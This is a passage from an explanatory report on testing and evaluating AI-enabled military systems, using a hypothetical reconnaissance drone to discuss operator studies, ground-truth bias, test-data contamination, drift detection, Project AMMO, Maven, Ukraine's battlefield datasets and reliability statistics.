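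Testers can easily log button presses, response times and overrides on every flight. But if response times fall from four seconds to one over a month, the operator may have become more skilled or less careful. Testers can find out which by adding some boxes that mark the wrong objects to simulated missions, because a skilled operator will still reject them.

### What the Pentagon requires testers to evaluate

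Paragraph 3.3 of the Department of Defense manual lists what operational testers must evaluate about human-machine integration. The left column below summarises the list, and the right column gives possible tests for the drone.

| Required evaluation | Possible test for the drone |
|---|---|
| The tasks of the whole system, including the human, and what might prevent success | List every step from take-off to report, and who or what performs it |
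| Usability | System Usability Scale and timed tasks |
| Accuracy, unintended tasks, response time and workload | Team accuracy, time from first box to report, and the most boxes the system can process in an hour |
| How well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, even outside its expected performance envelope | Stop a simulated flight, in clear air and in heavy dust, and ask where the drone will turn next |
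| Confidence between user and system, including whether users can interpret its decisions | Trust ratings for each condition, compared with reliance |
| Users' ability to recognise and react to unexpected behaviour | Insert a wrong turn and time the operator's response |
| Instructions and resources for users | Have a new crew operate the drone using only the issued instructions |
| Effectiveness and suitability of the human-machine team | Fly complete missions with and without the AI |

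"Workload" in this list means how much work the system can handle, so a NASA-TLX score would not satisfy that item. The paragraph specifies no instruments or pass marks, so programmes can fit the tests to their own systems, but two programmes may meet the same requirement with results that nobody can compare.

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook advises testers to match tests to the human's role. If the operator approves each action, testers should focus on whether the display supports an informed decision. If the operator only supervises, they should test whether the system detects and reports anomalies and whether the operator responds effectively. If nobody supervises the system during its task, they should check that it acts reliably within the orders it received. The guidebook describes the department's models and measures of human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive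 or mature".

### Experiments with people and AI

In a testbed with a real operator, testers can choose when the AI makes a mistake, whereas on live flights they might wait weeks for the mistake they want to study. But if testers insert too many mistakes, operators become more watchful than they would be in service. The National Academies recommend modular testbeds in which researchers can swap the data, the algorithm or the decision aid without rebuilding the rest. The Academies also warn that a testbed without some real-world uncertainty will miss a critical element.

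In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own forces or the enemy. After five practice rounds, each cadet judged ten aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds, the cadet then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

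In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice less than half as often as the public did. The rates were 3.9% and 9.0% of all trials in these rounds, including those in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, according to the researchers' statistical model.

Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as similar reluctance to follow an algorithm. The number of trials makes this interpretation doubtful. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so one would expect about 524 trials with advice. The researchers counted 516, so their count seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept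 that answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The researchers acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the AI.

The experiment also illustrates the difference between trusting AI and relying on it. On a scale from 0 to 1, average stated trust was 0.61 among the cadets and 0.59 among the public, yet the two groups behaved quite differently. Stated trust also did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice. However, the questions were about AI in general, and questions about this particular adviser might have predicted behaviour better.

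The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they read that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. For the public, the difference was negligible. Operators should therefore have the same information about a system in tests as they would in the field.

The experiment has several limitations. The cadets averaged 77% in the practice rounds, while the public averaged 52%, little better than guessing between two answers. The statistical model adjusts for this gap, but other differences between the groups could still have affected the results. Cadets are also not experienced officers, and the experiment was a survey of about 12 minutes with no lives at stake. It tested whether people followed wrong advice, but not whether they would notice something when the AI gave no alert, as the drone's operator would have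 to if the detector drew no box around the tank beside the barn.

Other recent studies come closer to operating a real aircraft but involve fewer people or are less controlled. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examines how trust grows and declines during autonomous flights of an aircraft that can also carry a pilot. The researchers, from the Canadian company Ribbit, Canada's defence research agency and the Royal Canadian Air Force, argue that the usual models treat trust as fixed, even though it changes with the factors behind it. Their case study covers normal operations, so it offers ideas about how trust develops but little evidence about how it recovers after a serious failure.

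*A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) describes a simulated rescue drone with an AI assistant. Seven participants rated mental demand, effort and frustration from 1 to 5, with and without the assistant. These are three of the six NASA-TLX scales, and they omit time pressure, which matters a great deal in a rescue. Chance is also a serious problem with so few participants. Even if the assistant made no difference, at least six of the seven would rate the same condition better about one time in eight.

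### Twenty operators and a million model runs

A computer can run the detector on a million pictures, but a study of the whole team may have only 20 operators. Helmer and colleagues say that testers of most systems can expect tens of participants at best.

Suppose each of 20 operators sees 100 outputs, five of them wrong. On average they correct 20% of the errors, but individual rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The standard error of the average is then about 5 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 30%. If testers show each operator 50 errors instead of five, the standard error falls only to 3.6 points, because there are still only 20 operators. With 200 operators and five errors each, it would fall to 1.6 points.

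Testers must also measure wrong overrides precisely. If the model is 95% accurate, a one-percentage-point change in the rate of wrong overrides changes the team's accuracy by almost a full point, while a ten-point change in the correction rate changes it by only half a point.

A *within-subject design* makes better use of a small group. Each operator works both with and without the AI, and testers compare that person's two scores. This removes much of the variation due to operator skill. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, comparing ten operators who use the AI with ten who don't gives a standard error of 4.5 points. If all 20 work both ways and their two scores have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is 1.4 points. A study with separate groups would need about 200 operators to be as precise.

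When the same operators work both with and without the AI, the order matters because they may improve with practice or get tired. Half should start with the AI and half without it. The two sessions also need different but equally difficult missions, or operators will remember where the tanks were. Some learning may also carry over, since an operator who has learned from the detector to look for track marks can't forget this before the unaided session. In that case, separate groups are better, although they need more people.

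Those 20 operators also have to resemble the people who will use the drone. Porter and colleagues suggest that for systems that truly work as teammates, testers should treat the human partner as a test condition and repeat test points with different types of people. If all 20 operators are experienced drone pilots, the results may not apply to infantry soldiers with two weeks of training.

Testers who are short of operators could simulate more by fitting a statistical model to the recorded responses of the operators they have. The model might confirm a box with a probability that depends on the confidence score, the dust and the number of boxes waiting. Testers could then run it with the detector through a million missions. Those missions would repeat any errors the model had learned from the 20 people, and would leave out any fatigue or boredom that the original sessions were too short to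 produce.

Helmer and colleagues say that nobody yet has a validated way to simulate human users. Porter and colleagues argue that a program able to make the same decisions as a person would already have solved the problem of AI, so real people must take part in the simulation for now. Simple simulated users can still show what would happen under a range of assumptions. For example, testers could vary the correction rate from 0% to 70% to find the rate at which the system becomes unacceptable, then use their few real operators to estimate whether the team is above or below it. They should also check the simulated user's predictions against operators whose data they didn't use to build it.

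### How operators change over time

An operator's performance in the first week with a system may not predict their performance in the sixth month. An early test may underestimate the team because new operators are slow and make mistakes with the controls, or overestimate it because they still check carefully. If the operator of version B becomes complacent and corrects 30% of the detector's errors instead of 70%, the team's accuracy falls from 96.1% to 92.1%, even though the detector has not changed.

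Porter and colleagues think a short operational test with new operators is unlikely to reveal complacency. They recommend that units use the system for a long time before the formal test, and that the test itself be long when the operator's job is to monitor. They are especially sceptical of programmes that add human oversight to make up for a system's faults. People are worst at catching rare failures that need a quick response, so such programmes should have to demonstrate that the oversight works.

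People also adapt to how a machine behaves. The National Academies describe an experiment in which an AI teammate volunteered information less often than human teammates did. Over time the humans became less forthcoming too, and the team's coordination suffered. A test that ended after the first session could have missed this.

Operators may also lose the skill of finding vehicles without the detector. The loss will not show up in ordinary flights until the detector fails or the enemy jams the link that carries its boxes. Testers can look for it by switching off the detector in a training session every few months and comparing the results with the operator's earlier unaided scores. The sessions must be equally difficult, or a harder set of pictures will look like a loss of skill.

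Units change how they work. If a unit assigns four drones to each operator to reduce staffing, results from operators with one drone no longer apply. Crews also change, which can make averages misleading. When new operators replace some of the experienced ones, the unit's correction rate may stay the same even as the remaining experienced operators grow complacent, because the new ones are more attentive. Testers should record each operator's experience and, where possible, follow the same people over time.

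An update can disrupt habits that operators took months to form. Operators of version B may have learned that it mistakes harvesters for tanks when the sun is low. A new version recognises harvesters and is 93% accurate overall, but makes most of its errors over stubble. Operators keep checking harvesters and correct only 20% of the new errors. With the same 1% rate of wrong overrides, the team's accuracy falls from 96.1% to 93.5%, even though the model's own accuracy has risen by three points.

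The National Academies recommend testing with users before each software update, especially when it changes the display or the system's behaviour, and monitoring the human-AI team for as long as the system is in use. They also stress that training cannot replace proper design and testing. Tests before an update to the drone should include some operators who have used the old version for months, because newcomers won't have the habits that the update could turn into mistakes.

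## Turning field data into test evidence

A recording from a real mission becomes test evidence only after someone has established what was actually on the ground. Developers also want these recordings to train the next version of the detector, but a recording used for training is no longer a fair test.

### From sortie to evidence

Suppose the drone films a farm at 2:20 in the afternoon. The detector boxes an object beside a barn with a score of 0.64, and the operator confirms it as a tank. The record then goes through eight steps:

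| Step | What happens to the record |
|---|---|
| Download | A soldier connects the drone after landing, and software checks that the log is complete |
| Time alignment | Software puts the video, the operator's button presses and other units' reports on a common clock |
| Ground truth | An analyst looks for independent evidence of what stood beside the barn, such as a patrol's photograph |
| Labelling | Two people separately draw boxes around every vehicle in the frames and name its type |
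| Quality check | A third person settles disagreements and removes damaged or duplicate frames |
| Version tag | Software adds the versions of the detector, planner and display, and the confidence threshold |
| Storage by condition | The database files the record under stubble, low sun, light dust and a height of 400 metres |
| Release | A data manager sends the record to the developers or to independent testers |

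The labellers should not see the detector's boxes. People tend to accept a box that is already on the screen, so the labels would repeat some of the detector's errors, and testers would be scoring the detector partly against its own output. But labelling from scratch is slower. If it takes 60 seconds a frame, 10,000 frames take 167 hours, compared with 42 hours if correcting the detector's boxes takes 15 seconds a frame. One compromise is to correct the detector's boxes on every frame, also label a random tenth of the frames from scratch, and check how far the two sets of labels differ on that tenth.

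Testers should also count encounters instead of frames. A tank that stays in view for ten seconds may appear in 300 frames, but together they are close to a single observation. Counting frames would give one long look at an easy tank more weight than a hundred brief glimpses of difficult ones.

Flights on which nothing happened belong in the database too, because testers need them to work out how often the detector raises false alarms.

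### Why ground truth is hard to get in combat

On a test range, the test team knows where every target stood because it put them there. The US Air Force's 46th Test Squadron supplies this "truth data" for physical objects in real time, according to the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a summary of a June 2022 workshop. In combat, the enemy hides its vehicles, and any tank that nobody saw is unlabeled in the data.

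Damage reports are also unreliable. A crew that sees smoke may report a destroyed tank when the missile hit a decoy. Two units may claim the same tank. A satellite image taken the next day may show bare ground because the enemy towed the wreck away or because there was never a tank there.

Operators also introduce a systematic error by looking mainly where the detector has drawn a box. Suppose a district contains 100 tanks and the detector boxes 60 of them. Operators check those boxes and label all 60 tanks. Patrols and other sensors later find 10 of the 40 that the detector missed. The database now holds 70 tanks, of which the detector found 60, so its measured recall is 86%, while its true recall is 60%.

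As a formula,

**measured recall = r / (r + (1 − r) × f)**

where r is the true recall and f is the share of missed tanks that somebody finds later. In the example, f is 25%. If the unit comes to trust the drone and sends out fewer patrols, f might fall to 5%. Measured recall would then rise to 97%, although the detector has not improved. If nobody ever finds a missed tank, measured recall is 100% however bad the detector is.

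Measured precision can be too high for a similar reason. Suppose 80 of 100 boxes are correct, and the operator confirms all 80 along with 15 of the 20 wrong ones. An analyst who uses the operator's confirmations as ground truth will calculate a precision of 95% instead of 80%.

Testers can correct for the missing labels by taking a random sample of all the video and labelling every vehicle in it. This is slow when vehicles are rare. If one ten-second clip in 50 contains a vehicle, they must examine 5,000 clips to find 100 vehicles, which takes 250 hours at three minutes a clip. The labels will also leave out vehicles that a person can't see in the video, such as a tank under trees.

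An independent observer can help estimate how many hidden vehicles the detector misses. Suppose a patrol that has not seen the drone's reports finds 30 tanks, and the detector had boxed 18 of them. The estimated recall is 60%, though with only 30 tanks the true figure could plausibly be from about 42% to 78%. The estimate will be too high if the patrol and the drone both tend to find tanks in the open, or if headquarters sent the patrol to places the drone had reported.

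### Four kinds of dataset

DoD Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense manual on operational testing of AI, divides data into four kinds:

| Dataset | Contents | Purpose | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Real data, synthetic data or both | Teaching the model | Developers |
| Validation | Data from the same population as the training data | Checking the model's learning and adjusting its settings | Developers |
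| Test | Data that may come from the same population | Measuring what the finished model can and cannot do | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Realistic data with no item in common with the other three sets | Measuring how the model copes with new and changing conditions | Testers only |

Developers use the validation set to choose *hyperparameters*, settings that control learning, such as how strongly each example changes the model. This indirectly fits the model to the validation data, even though the model never trains on that data. Sharing the ordinary test set helps developers and testers evaluate the model consistently, but it also lets developers keep adjusting the model until it does well on those particular images.

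The independent set must include familiar conditions, unfamiliar ones and faulty inputs. For the drone, it might contain stubble fields like those in the training data, a new type of camouflage net, and frames garbled by the radio link. Under the manual, testers can judge whether the test data are adequate by measuring how much they differ from the training data and checking whether they include combinations of features found in the field, such as dust with a low sun.

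Testers must withhold the data they reserve for independent operational testing. The programme manager and the test organisations appoint a *trusted agent* to help build and maintain the test datasets, but the manual does not define who may fill this role. At the National Academies workshop, Jane Pinelis of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) said that her office similarly withholds test data from companies that build products for it, though it tries to make its own testing tools available to them.

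The Department of Defense also expects the independent set to grow and become more comprehensive, but this provision is weaker than the rule on withholding. The manual lists growth as something that testing of a model "may include" and adds that plans "should" define it. Programmes must, however, describe how they will develop and maintain the set.

Growth matters because repeated use makes a test set less reliable, even if no developer ever sees an image from it. Suppose a manufacturer submits 20 versions of the detector for a test on 400 vehicles, and each version has a true recall of 80%. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 84% on average, and the manufacturer will probably choose that version. Testers can reduce this effect by adding new data, limiting the number of submissions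 or reporting only whether a version passed.

### Keeping training data out of the test

Testing a detector on data it was trained on, a problem called *contamination*, makes it look better than it is. Suppose testers score a retrained version of the detector on 1,000 vehicles recorded in the field, without knowing that developers trained it on 400 of them. It finds 98% of those 400 and 75% of the rest, so its overall recall is 84%. On next month's missions, where every vehicle is new to it, it will find about 75%.

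If software randomly assigns 80% of individual frames to training and 20% to testing, about 240 of the 300 frames of one tank go into training and about 60 into the test. Removing exact duplicates does not solve this, because all 300 frames show the same tank beside the same barn in the same light. Data managers should therefore assign each whole mission to either training or testing. They should also keep together missions that filmed the same place in the same week, since a tank may stand in one field for days.

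Data managers should randomly assign each mission's data to developers or testers when the data arrive, before anyone has seen how the detector performed. They might give four missions in five to the developers and one to the testers. If they choose later, developers will ask for the failures, which are the most useful examples for training. The testers would be left with the easier missions, and measured recall would rise again.

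Random assignment works badly for rare conditions. If only five flights have encountered fresh snow, giving all five to the developers leaves none for testing the detector in snow, but withholding two for testing may give soldiers a worse detector. Testers could reserve new data for testing for six months, then release them for training once newer recordings can replace them. They would then also have to run the old version of the detector on the new test set to tell whether a change in the score came from the software or from the data.

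Retraining on field data can also make a model worse. The National Academies committee that studied Air Force AI in 2023 expected more operational data to improve models overall, but warned that corrupted or poisoned data could make them perform much worse. An enemy might, for example, leave decoys where it expects a drone to film them. The committee says regression testing is necessary after any retraining in the field. Some of the test data should come from other sources, such as a test range, because data that fooled the labellers could otherwise end up in both the training and test sets.

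### Detecting drift

The Department of Defense manual requires test organisations to make it possible to detect data drift in time. *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023), a presentation from the Pentagon's operational test office, also calls for monitoring deployed models for any resulting drift in behaviour.

The easiest check is to compare the field inputs with the training data. Suppose developers trained the detector on video that was 60% grass, 30% stubble and 10% snow, and this month's flights were 20% grass, 30% stubble and 50% snow. Half the sum of the absolute changes, (40 + 0 + 40) / 2, is 40 percentage points. Zero would mean the same mix as in training, and 100 would mean no overlap.

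Software can compare brightness and contrast in the same way. It can also compare *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to summarise each image. In one CDAO test that Pinelis described, testers calculate how far a new data point lies from the model's training data. Testers can make all these comparisons without labels. But a two-hour flight produces 216,000 frames, enough to make almost any difference statistically significant, so testers must decide how large a difference has to be before it matters.

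A second check tracks the detector's confidence. If the average score of its bounding boxes falls from 0.80 to 0.68, something has probably changed. But the detector can be confidently wrong. For example, it may give a new inflatable decoy a score of 0.90.

Only an audit of labelled data measures performance directly. Testers draw a random sample of the detector's boxes, find out which are correct and compare the result with the earlier precision. The standard error for a sample of n boxes is

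**√(p × (1 − p) / n)**

where p is the earlier precision. If p is 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points for 100 boxes and 6 points for 25. Suppose the audit finds a precision of 80%, and testers raise an alarm whenever a result is at least two standard errors below 90%:

| | 100 boxes | 25 boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the fall, in standard errors | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Chance of a result this low if precision is still 90% | About 1 in 500 | About 1 in 10 |
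| Chance of an alarm if precision really is 80% | 87% | 38% |

With 25 boxes, testers would miss a real fall to 80% more than half the time. The boxes should also come from many flights, because 100 boxes from one dusty afternoon are weak evidence of performance over the rest of the month. To measure recall, testers need the random sample of all the video, because a missed tank has no box to audit.

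Input drift and loss of performance can each happen without the other. A new lens might give every picture a warmer tint, which would set off the input checks even if the detector still found just as many tanks. Conversely, if the enemy starts to carry rockets in the same lorries that farmers use, the pictures look the same but the correct answers have changed, and comparing inputs will not reveal the change.

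Precision can also fall when the detector has not changed, because most of the tanks have left the district, as in the earlier example. Testers can recognise this case by checking whether the detector still finds the same share of vehicles and draws false boxes over the same share of empty ground.

### Project AMMO

The US Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) updates the models that underwater drones use to recognise mines. The drones scan the seabed with sonar, and sailors review the images to tell explosives from objects such as fish traps. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the models need rapid retraining for new areas, because an object looks different against sand than against rock or debris. An official at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, said, for example, that the bottom of the Red Sea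 does not look like the seabed off Hawaii.

The project's best-known result comes from an exercise in autumn 2023, in which the time needed to update a model fell by 97%, from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. Part of the gain came from sending new models by radio when the drones surfaced, instead of taking the drones out of the water. The figure measures update speed, not whether the updated model found more mines.

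Other figures are claims by people involved in the project. The DIU's Navy lead told Bloomberg that the technology had halved the time needed to search the seabed, and that missions were two days shorter and needed 10 fewer sailors. These savings would be benefits, but a search can also become faster because the model passes fewer images to the sailors, including fewer of mines.

Domino Data Lab, which supplies the main software platform, makes larger claims. Its *Mean time to effect* (2026) reports that retraining time has fallen from 12 months to 6 days and deployment time from 6 months to 6 days. The account of the 2023 exercise gives six months as the time for a model update, so the two sources seem to use different baselines. Domino does not describe the tests that a new model must pass within those six days.

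*US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026) reports that the platform also lets the Navy monitor how models perform in the field and correct their failures. Another supplier, Fiddler AI, provides drift detection. Its *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* describes comparing field images with training images and investigating why the model mistook sonar images of planes for ships.

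Funding has grown quickly. The DIU's first contracts with five companies had a combined ceiling of $7.5 million. Domino received $16.5 million in 2025 and, in April 2026, a contract worth up to $99.7 million. Reuters linked the new contract to clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. In a hypothetical example, Domino's chief operating officer told Reuters that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones "in a week rather than a year".

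The strait also shows why speed is easier to measure than detection. The Navy can count the mines it has cleared there, but not the ones it has missed. On a range, it can lay dummy mines in known positions and count how many a new model finds.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to label objects in drone video automatically. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a command platform built by the software company Palantir that combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports and identifies possible targets. On 9 March 2026, the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a "program of record" by the end of September, a status that brings stable long-term funding. The order also moved oversight of Maven to the CDAO, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax.

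Few accuracy figures are public, and they are old. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the software identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy a week after the first combat trials began. In test results that became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Maven's training data came largely from deserts, and it did worse in other terrain. The lower figure does not show that Maven got worse after 2017, because the objects, the terrain and the definition of a correct answer may all have differed.

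The XVIII Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which began in late 2020. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports at least 10 rounds. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from Georgetown University's CSET, presents the exercises as successful cooperation between soldiers and technology companies. Exercises can provide good ground truth because the organisers know where the targets are. But if the companies use one round to improve the software, that round's targets cannot independently test the improved version.

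Most of the figures from 2026 measure use or speed:

| Claim | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour | Output, whether right or wrong |
| About 20 people match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell in the Iraq war | Staffing |
| Maven helped process 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran | Output in combat |
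| More than 100,000 personnel use Maven | Adoption |

The first three claims come from Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, which attributes the hourly figure to the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The number of users comes from a Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). The user count is weak evidence about target detection because, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, the Pentagon now also uses Maven for logistics, force readiness and budget data.

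Speed may make errors harder to catch. If 20 people had to review 1,000 recommendations an hour, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time. At a precision of 90%, 100 of the 1,000 recommendations would be wrong.

Measuring how accurate Maven was against Iran would require independently checking a random sample of its recommendations, including those that commanders rejected. The record would also have to show which component produced each recommendation, because an error by a language model needs a different remedy from an error by an image detector. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used the language model Claude through Maven.

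### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine has collected millions of hours of drone video since Russia's invasion in February 2022, according to The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage*. In 2026, Ukraine began opening its data to developers on a large scale through two platforms.

The first, Brave1 Dataroom, runs on Palantir software. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) describes it as a secure environment where Ukrainian companies can train and validate their algorithms. More than 100 companies had access by 11 June, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software*.

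The second, Avengers Labs, is open to foreign companies as well. Ukraine's defence minister announced on 12 March that allies could train models on the country's data, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*. He said the data included millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights. On 24 August, Britain signed an agreement to become the first foreign partner. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British companies can use the platform.

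The archive holds more than five million frames, including some of tanks in winter and trucks at night. Companies work inside a closed system and cannot download the raw data, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which relays a New York Times report. Access is free, but companies must license the resulting software to the Ukrainian army.

A closed system could help prevent contamination, because its operator can record which frames each company used for training and keep others sealed for testing. How Ukraine chose the frames also matters. Five million consecutive frames at 30 a second would be only 46 hours of video, a tiny part of the collection. If analysts mostly picked scenes in which someone had spotted a target, the archive will contain few of the vehicles that everyone missed. A model could then score well on the archive and still miss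 the same kinds of vehicle in the field.

The performance figures are claims, not simple counts like the size of the archive and the number of companies. Ukraine's defence ministry says that systems trained on the data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). Nobody knows the total number of enemy targets, so the 70% is probably a share of recorded targets. If so, it could be too high for the same reason as the drone's measured recall. "Help identify" may also include targets that a soldier noticed first.

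In the report relayed by Fakti.bg, the head of one company claims a rate of false signals below 5% during training. This could mean that fewer than 5% of the model's boxes were wrong, a precision above 95%. It could also mean that fewer than 5% of frames contained false boxes, which at 30 frames a second might still be more than one false box a second. Either way, the figure doesn't measure performance in combat.

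The archive is also of limited use to British companies as test evidence for their own forces, because it shows Russian equipment in Ukrainian terrain, filmed largely with the cameras Ukraine's forces use. Strong results on this footage are good evidence that a detector works in those conditions, but testing it on a British drone with a different camera over a different country would require new recordings with their own ground truth.

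## What the accumulated record can prove

Suppose the reconnaissance drone has flown 300 missions, and analysts have found out what was on the ground for each one. A commander wants to know how often the drone will fail. The number of past failures isn't enough to answer this, because the missions may all have taken place in good weather or with an older version of the detector.

### How many clean missions are enough

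For this purpose, a mission fails if the drone and its operator report a tank that is not there. If each mission has a probability p of failing, and the missions are independent, the chance that n missions in a row succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A drone with a failure rate of 1% would complete 100 missions without a failure 37% of the time, so 100 successes are weak evidence that the rate is lower. For 299 missions the chance falls to just under 5%, and testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The number of missions they need is

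**n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)**

which gives 299 for p = 1% and 2,995 for p = 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, n failure-free missions put an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate.

The 95% means that a drone with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass this test at most one time in 20. The probability that this particular drone meets the standard is a different figure, which also depends on what testers knew about the drone beforehand.

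A good drone can easily fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 missions without a failure. Testers can allow one failure if they fly 473 missions, or two if they fly 628. They have to choose the rule before the first flight, because starting with 299 missions and adding more each time the drone fails would give a poor drone several chances to pass.

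The missions may also not be independent. Suppose the unit flew its 300 missions on 30 afternoons, ten at a time, and the light each afternoon determined whether all ten succeeded or all ten failed. The unit has made only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5% instead of 1.0%. Real missions usually fall somewhere between these extremes. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) handles such cases by adding a second unknown, the probability that one failure directly follows another.

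Testers must also choose what to measure failures against, such as hours or flights. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that dangerous failures of flight-control computers are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour. The drone's hours flying to and from the search area would lower its failure rate per hour without making its reports more reliable.

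### A total can hide an untested condition

Suppose the drone completed all 300 missions without a failure, but only 20 of them took place in snow:

| Conditions | Failure-free missions | Upper limit on failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 280 | 1.1% |
| Snow | 20 | 13.9% |
| All | 300 | 1.0% |

The 1.0% limit applies only to future missions with the same mix of weather as the trial, in which one mission in 15 was in snow. Suppose the drone fails on 10% of its missions in snow and never in clear weather. It would have a 12% chance of completing 20 snow missions without a failure, and its average failure rate for the trial's mix of weather would be only 0.67%. In a winter month with snow on half the missions, it would fail on 5% of all its missions.

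Testing every condition separately soon requires a large number of missions. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in each of ten conditions is below 1%, testers need 2,990 failure-free missions. Any of the ten claims could still be wrong by chance. To be 95% confident that all ten are right, testers can require 99.5% confidence for each, which takes 528 failure-free missions per condition, or 5,280 in total. Testing every combination of three factors with four settings each takes 19,136 missions, even at 95% confidence per combination.

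Testers have to decide before the trial which conditions matter enough to need their own limit. If they search a finished record for the worst group instead, they will probably find a bad one by chance. If 300 missions all have a true failure rate of 1% and are split into 30 groups of ten, there is a 95% chance that at least one group will have an observed failure rate of 10% or more. Such a group is weak evidence of a real difference, but a good reason to fly more missions under those conditions.

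### After a software update

Every two months the manufacturer replaces the detector, and testers have to decide how much of the old record still applies. They can do this with *Bayesian updating*. They start with a *prior*, a distribution that describes how likely they consider each possible failure rate, and revise it as results arrive. The revised distribution is the *posterior*. If they start with a uniform prior, under which every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the average of the posterior after n missions with k failures is

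**(k + 1) / (n + 2)**

With one failure in 300 missions, this gives 2/302, or 0.66%.

Now suppose the new version completes 100 missions without a failure. Testers can give each old mission a weight w between 0 and 1, so that at half weight the 300 missions and one failure count as 150 missions and half a failure. The average becomes

**(w × old failures + new failures + 1) / (w × old missions + new missions + 2)**

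Statisticians call this a *power prior*, because it is equivalent to raising the probability of the old results to the power w. The last column below shows what happens if the new version fails three times in its 100 missions:

| Weight of the old missions | Average, no new failures | 95% upper limit, no new failures | Average, three new failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.50% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
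| Half | 0.60% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| None | 0.98% | 2.9% | 3.9% |

The weight given to old missions can decide whether a new version passes. If the requirement is 95% confidence in a failure rate below 2%, the new version passes after 100 clean missions if the old missions count fully or half, but fails if testers discard them. The old data are most misleading when the new version is worse. If it fails three times in 100 missions, counting the old missions fully makes it look more than three times as reliable as it does on its own record. Testers should fix the weight before they see the new results and report the new version's results separately.

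### What could justify a weight

The formula does not supply the weight, so testers need engineering evidence about what has changed to choose it. If an update only adds a battery warning, the detector's old record still applies in full, although the new warning may affect how the operator works. If the manufacturer has replaced the neural network with one of a different design, there is little reason to count the old missions.

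Most updates fall between these cases, because the manufacturer keeps the design and retrains the detector on new images. Testers can run both versions on the recorded video from the 300 old missions. If the boxes differ in ways that matter on 12 missions, analysts need to re-examine only those 12. The results from the other 288 carry over, because the new version would have shown the operator the same boxes. This comparison does not work if the update changes the route planner, since a different decision could have taken the drone somewhere it never filmed. It also provides no evidence about conditions that the old missions never included.

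*Hierarchical models* use the history of earlier updates to set the weight. They treat each version's failure rate as a draw from a common distribution, and estimate from past versions how widely the rates vary. In a simple case, the estimate for a new version is

**(K × m + k) / (K + n)**

where m is the average failure rate of earlier versions, k is the number of failures in the new version's n missions, and K is the number of missions that the earlier evidence is worth. Suppose m is 0.8% and the new version fails on two of its first 100 missions. If the true rates of earlier versions had a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points, K is about 400 and the estimate is 1.0%. If the standard deviation was 1.4 points, K is only about 40 and the estimate is 1.7%, much closer to the new version's own 2%. Testers can use the same method to share evidence between related conditions, such as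 light and heavy snow.

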